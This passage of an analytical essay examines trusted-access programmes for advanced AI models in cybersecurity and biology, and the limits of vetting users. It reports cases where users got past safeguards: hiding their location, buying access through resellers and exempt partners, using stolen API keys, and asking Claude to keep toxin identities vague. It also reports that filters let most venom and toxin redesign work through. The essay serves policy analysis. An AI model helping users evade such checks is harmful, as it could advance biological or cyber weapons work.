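| Specialized Access | None, because Anthropic reviews each application in depth with the US government | Also authority to test critical systems, and work that Red Team Access does not allow |

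To get Red Team Access, a company's in-house team must show that it has a security programme, with evidence such as a current ISO 27001 certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and provide professional certificates, published work or a redacted test report. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for finding a vulnerability. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval.

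Two days is quick for a company that plans ahead but too slow for one already under attack. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse of Claude, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes an intruder who went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A company that learned of the programme during such an attack would get access after the damage was done.

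Even after approval, an administrator must assign the access to particular users on most products, and a firm that tests clients' systems needs a separate approval, which takes about a week. If the stages run one after another and all meet their target times, a testing firm waits about three weeks before it can use Red Team Access for a client. Anthropic does give Defense Access to qualifying applicants for a higher tier while they wait, and it lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

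### Who is likely to be left out

Independent researchers can get only Defense Access, which lets them confirm bugs but not write exploits. Confirming a bug sometimes requires writing an exploit, so a freelance bug hunter could be blocked partway through a permitted task.

Small firms without an accreditation, a CVE credit or similar recognition can still apply for Red Team Access, but must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers. A firm with only one tester cannot qualify this way, however good that person is. These rules do make fraud harder, because an impostor can register a company quickly but would struggle to produce a year of trading, two certified testers and a recent client reference.

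The caps affect large organisations. Red Team Access allows up to 75 users, and in Anthropic's developer console every administrator counts towards that limit. An organisation with 200 testers and 10 administrators could give access to only 65 of the testers, about a third. If an organisation exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose access until it has 75 users or fewer.

Students can apply for Defense Access as individuals if they pay for a plan, and a university can apply as an organisation. But Anthropic says the tier is for people who regularly do security work, so someone still learning the profession may not have enough experience to qualify. Experts in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services cannot apply. The rules for Specialized Access do not exclude foreign organisations, but a foreign power grid operator might not want to tell the US government how its staff practise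 attacking the grid.

OpenAI says that individuals, companies and governments can apply for Daybreak Blue, and that an employee can start a company's application but an administrator has to approve and submit it. One approval covers both the developer interface and ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* allows users to test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, and forbids them to share or sell their access.

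Getting into the wrong tier can be almost as bad as being rejected. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that Daybreak Blue hardly improves on the public model for advanced requests, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95% of them in the company's own test.

In biology, OpenAI grants trusted access to its mainline models only to organisations, which excludes independent biologists. The proposed research must fit the organisation's mission. The organisation must also cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses its access in breach of the terms and a third party makes a claim. A large university has lawyers to assess that risk, but a small laboratory without them may decide not to apply.

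Verified experts can also lose access. OpenAI's biology terms let the company suspend or end access without a refund whenever it considers this necessary for safety, security or its business, and they include no appeal process. Anthropic can withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Both companies need to act quickly against impostors, but a mistaken withdrawal could stop a legitimate project midway. An appeal with a deadline would reduce that harm without preventing immediate suspension.

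### Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure

Anthropic's report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could help someone develop biological weapons. Some involved gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property.

| Research | What Anthropic's filter did |
|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity | Blocked the requests |
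| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Confined the work to two weaker models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Let Opus 5 draft a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Let most of the work through |
| Redesigning toxins | Let most of the work through |

Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries. It said they were working scientists and that it was not claiming they intended harm. *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (Volz, New York Times) quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, on the chikungunya case: "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." The company was concerned partly because a military institute was to carry out the work.

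The word "blocked" in the headline fits the first case much better than the last three. Anthropic says its filter allowed the venom and toxin work by design, because it was meant to keep novices away from known weapons. The company banned the accounts in those two cases for evading its regional restrictions. It concluded that no filter can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work, and that programmes for trusted users are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities.

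The cases support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. All five involved working scientists, at least some with real institutions behind them, so a credential check might well have confirmed their identities. Checking the institution would do more, but it could also block harmless work. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. If 30 were ordinary, banning those institutions would stop 30 harmless projects to stop five with dual-use potential, and some of the five might be legitimate too.

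### The scepticism it met

In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson collects reactions from Science and other publications. Kristian Andersen, a biologist, called the work "just basic research". Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, said it was impossible to tell how, if at all, the research related to a state weapons programme. Marc Eloit, a retired virologist from the Institut Pasteur, said that scientists without AI could have achieved every example he had seen, but that AI puts such methods within reach of more people.

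Outsiders also cannot check the cases, because Anthropic left out the details they would need. Combs (2026), in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a user on X who complained that the company's claims "cannot be verified". Two people read the report before its release. One, Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers", a much stronger claim than Anthropic made.

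Wain-Hobson, who writes about risky virology for the group Biosafety Now, thinks the sceptics overlooked that the users tried to hide their identities and get around the safeguards. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic does not serve the regions where these scientists worked, so a harmless scientist there would also have to hide their location to use Claude. If harmless and malicious users in those regions hide themselves equally often, hiding does not change the odds that a user is malicious. But the toxin researcher also told Claude to keep the identities of the toxin and viral proteins vague in progress reports, which is harder to explain this way because it would not help anyone get past a regional block.

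Koblentz suggested that a better judgement would require considering the researcher's publications and interests, the institution's affiliations, the source of the funding, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons programme. An AI company can easily look up publications but is much less likely to know about a secret weapons programme.

### When the credentials are real

Scientists in a weapons programme may not know its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation. It employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work. They could have passed an identity check and honestly answered every question about their intentions.

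A good professional record doesn't rule out malice either. One of the extortionists in Anthropic's report claimed to have broken into two companies and collected legitimate bug-bounty payments of $2,000 and $5,000 from them. If the claim is true, this person had the kind of record an honest bug hunter would cite in an application. Certificates have the same weakness, because they show that someone can break into a system but not whether they will do it only with permission.

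Insiders are a particular problem in biology because the people with the most access are often the most trusted. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. He died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the attacker had the credentials that a verification programme would look for.

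Under its biology terms, OpenAI asks institutions for regular access reviews, background checks where appropriate, and channels through which staff can report misconduct, including anonymously. Anthropic also asks organisations to attest that they have the required security controls. An honest organisation can easily provide this attestation, but it can easily be wrong if the organisation is careless.

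Attackers can bypass the check by stealing access from someone who has passed it. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals used a stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The programme's rule that users replace keys every seven days would have cut that time by at least two thirds, unless the thieves could also steal the replacements. In August, OpenAI planned to strengthen the checks that keep unauthorised users out of Daybreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026).

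Resellers are harder to stop. The chikungunya request led Anthropic to a platform that sold Claude access to dozens of life scientists in regions Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and soon used subscriptions registered to new identities. Requiring photo ID and selfies would make such identities harder to create, but the platform's customers also continued to reach Claude through partners exempt from data retention. Verifying a partner is of limited use if Anthropic cannot see whom that partner serves.

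Some evidence suggests that restricted access works. Anthropic reported no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models, which about 200 selected organisations could use by June. By the rule of thumb for zero events, no cases among 200 organisations rules out a misuse rate above about 1.5%, if Anthropic would have detected every case. This limit is reassuring but far too imprecise to test the earlier Bayes example, in which about 1 in 18,000 admitted users was malicious. The public Fable 5 also had no such cases, so we cannot tell whether selecting users or filtering their requests did more to prevent misuse.

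### Comparison with controls on DNA and pathogens

Biology already has systems that vet people and orders. Companies that make DNA to order can compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check the customer if the sequence looks dangerous. The US select-agent rules, which cover the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, require laboratories to register and the FBI to check the people who handle these materials.

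The systems for screening DNA orders and regulating select agents control more concrete things than an AI company does. A DNA order is an exact sequence that someone has to deliver to an address, and a select agent is a physical sample in a particular laboratory. A conversation about virus research may contain neither a complete sequence nor a sample, and the user can copy the answer as soon as it appears.

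These controls can also catch people whom AI verification has missed. If an AI company wrongly admits 5% of malicious applicants, and DNA screening independently misses 20% of those who then order dangerous sequences, only 1% get past both. An AI company can therefore tolerate a few more errors if the later controls are good. Gounder (2026) argues in *Anthropic report* that the September disclosure exposed gaps in DNA screening and in federal rules on risky research.

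State laboratories may not need to pass any of these checks. Anthropic thought the bird-flu researcher's group probably already had samples of the virus, and the orthopoxvirus application described access to high-containment facilities. Access to the AI model may be one of the few things an outside company can still refuse such groups.

### Who should decide who counts as an expert?

AI companies currently decide who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Security firms, which used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, now also compete on access to models. Anthropic has a conflict of interest because it sells its own security product and also decides which security companies can build products on Mythos. This doesn't mean it has rejected anyone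 to protect its sales, but a rejected company has no independent body to appeal to.

Andersen similarly objects that a company can decide for itself that some scientific research is dangerous and "just shut it down". Wain-Hobson replies that academics have been poor judges of their own risky experiments, and thinks they would disagree for too long to act in time.

The companies have an advantage over a government office because they can see how people use their models. Anthropic noticed the chikungunya grant application because its filter blocked it. An office that had only the scientist's CV would have missed it.

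Representative Greg Casar would rather not rely on companies to act voluntarily. "Right now, we're counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction," he said, according to Common Dreams. A government can use secret intelligence about foreign institutions, which Koblentz's approach requires and companies mostly lack. It can also give rejected applicants a legal right to a review, as the select-agent rules do.

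But governments can exclude people too broadly. The US order of June 2026 restricted access by nationality, a rule that is quick to apply but would have excluded a British vaccine researcher and admitted an American insider. Weber wants to deny access to researchers from Russia, China and North Korea, whose governments he says are developing biological weapons. That narrower rule would stop fewer harmless scientists, but still many if the 35 research efforts Anthropic reviewed are typical.

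Professional bodies already help with verification, since Anthropic accepts testing accreditations and individual certificates as evidence. They know their fields and have less commercial interest than Anthropic in who gets a model. However, they can judge competence better than loyalty, and an unconventional researcher may not belong to any of them.

Several AI companies could also accept a shared credential. Experts would apply once, and a company that caught an impostor could warn the others. Without a shared credential, impostors can try one company after another. If five companies each wrongly admit 5% of impostors, and their decisions are independent, an impostor who applies to all five has about a 23% chance of getting into at least one. With a single shared check of the same quality, the chance stays at 5%.

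A shared check also makes mistakes harder to escape. If it rejects 10% of legitimate experts, they lose access everywhere, whereas with five independent checks that each had the same error rate, almost nobody would fail all five. In practice the difference would be smaller, because a researcher without an institution would probably fail all five for the same reason. A shared system would therefore need a route for people without institutional backing, and appeals decided by someone other than the person who first rejected them.

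The same credential could give access to biological data as well as AI models. Guerra, a researcher at RAND, proposes tiered access to biological data so that legitimate scientists can use the datasets most open to misuse, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). With a shared credential, a scientist could go through one careful review instead of several quick ones, but someone who fooled that review would get both the model and the data.
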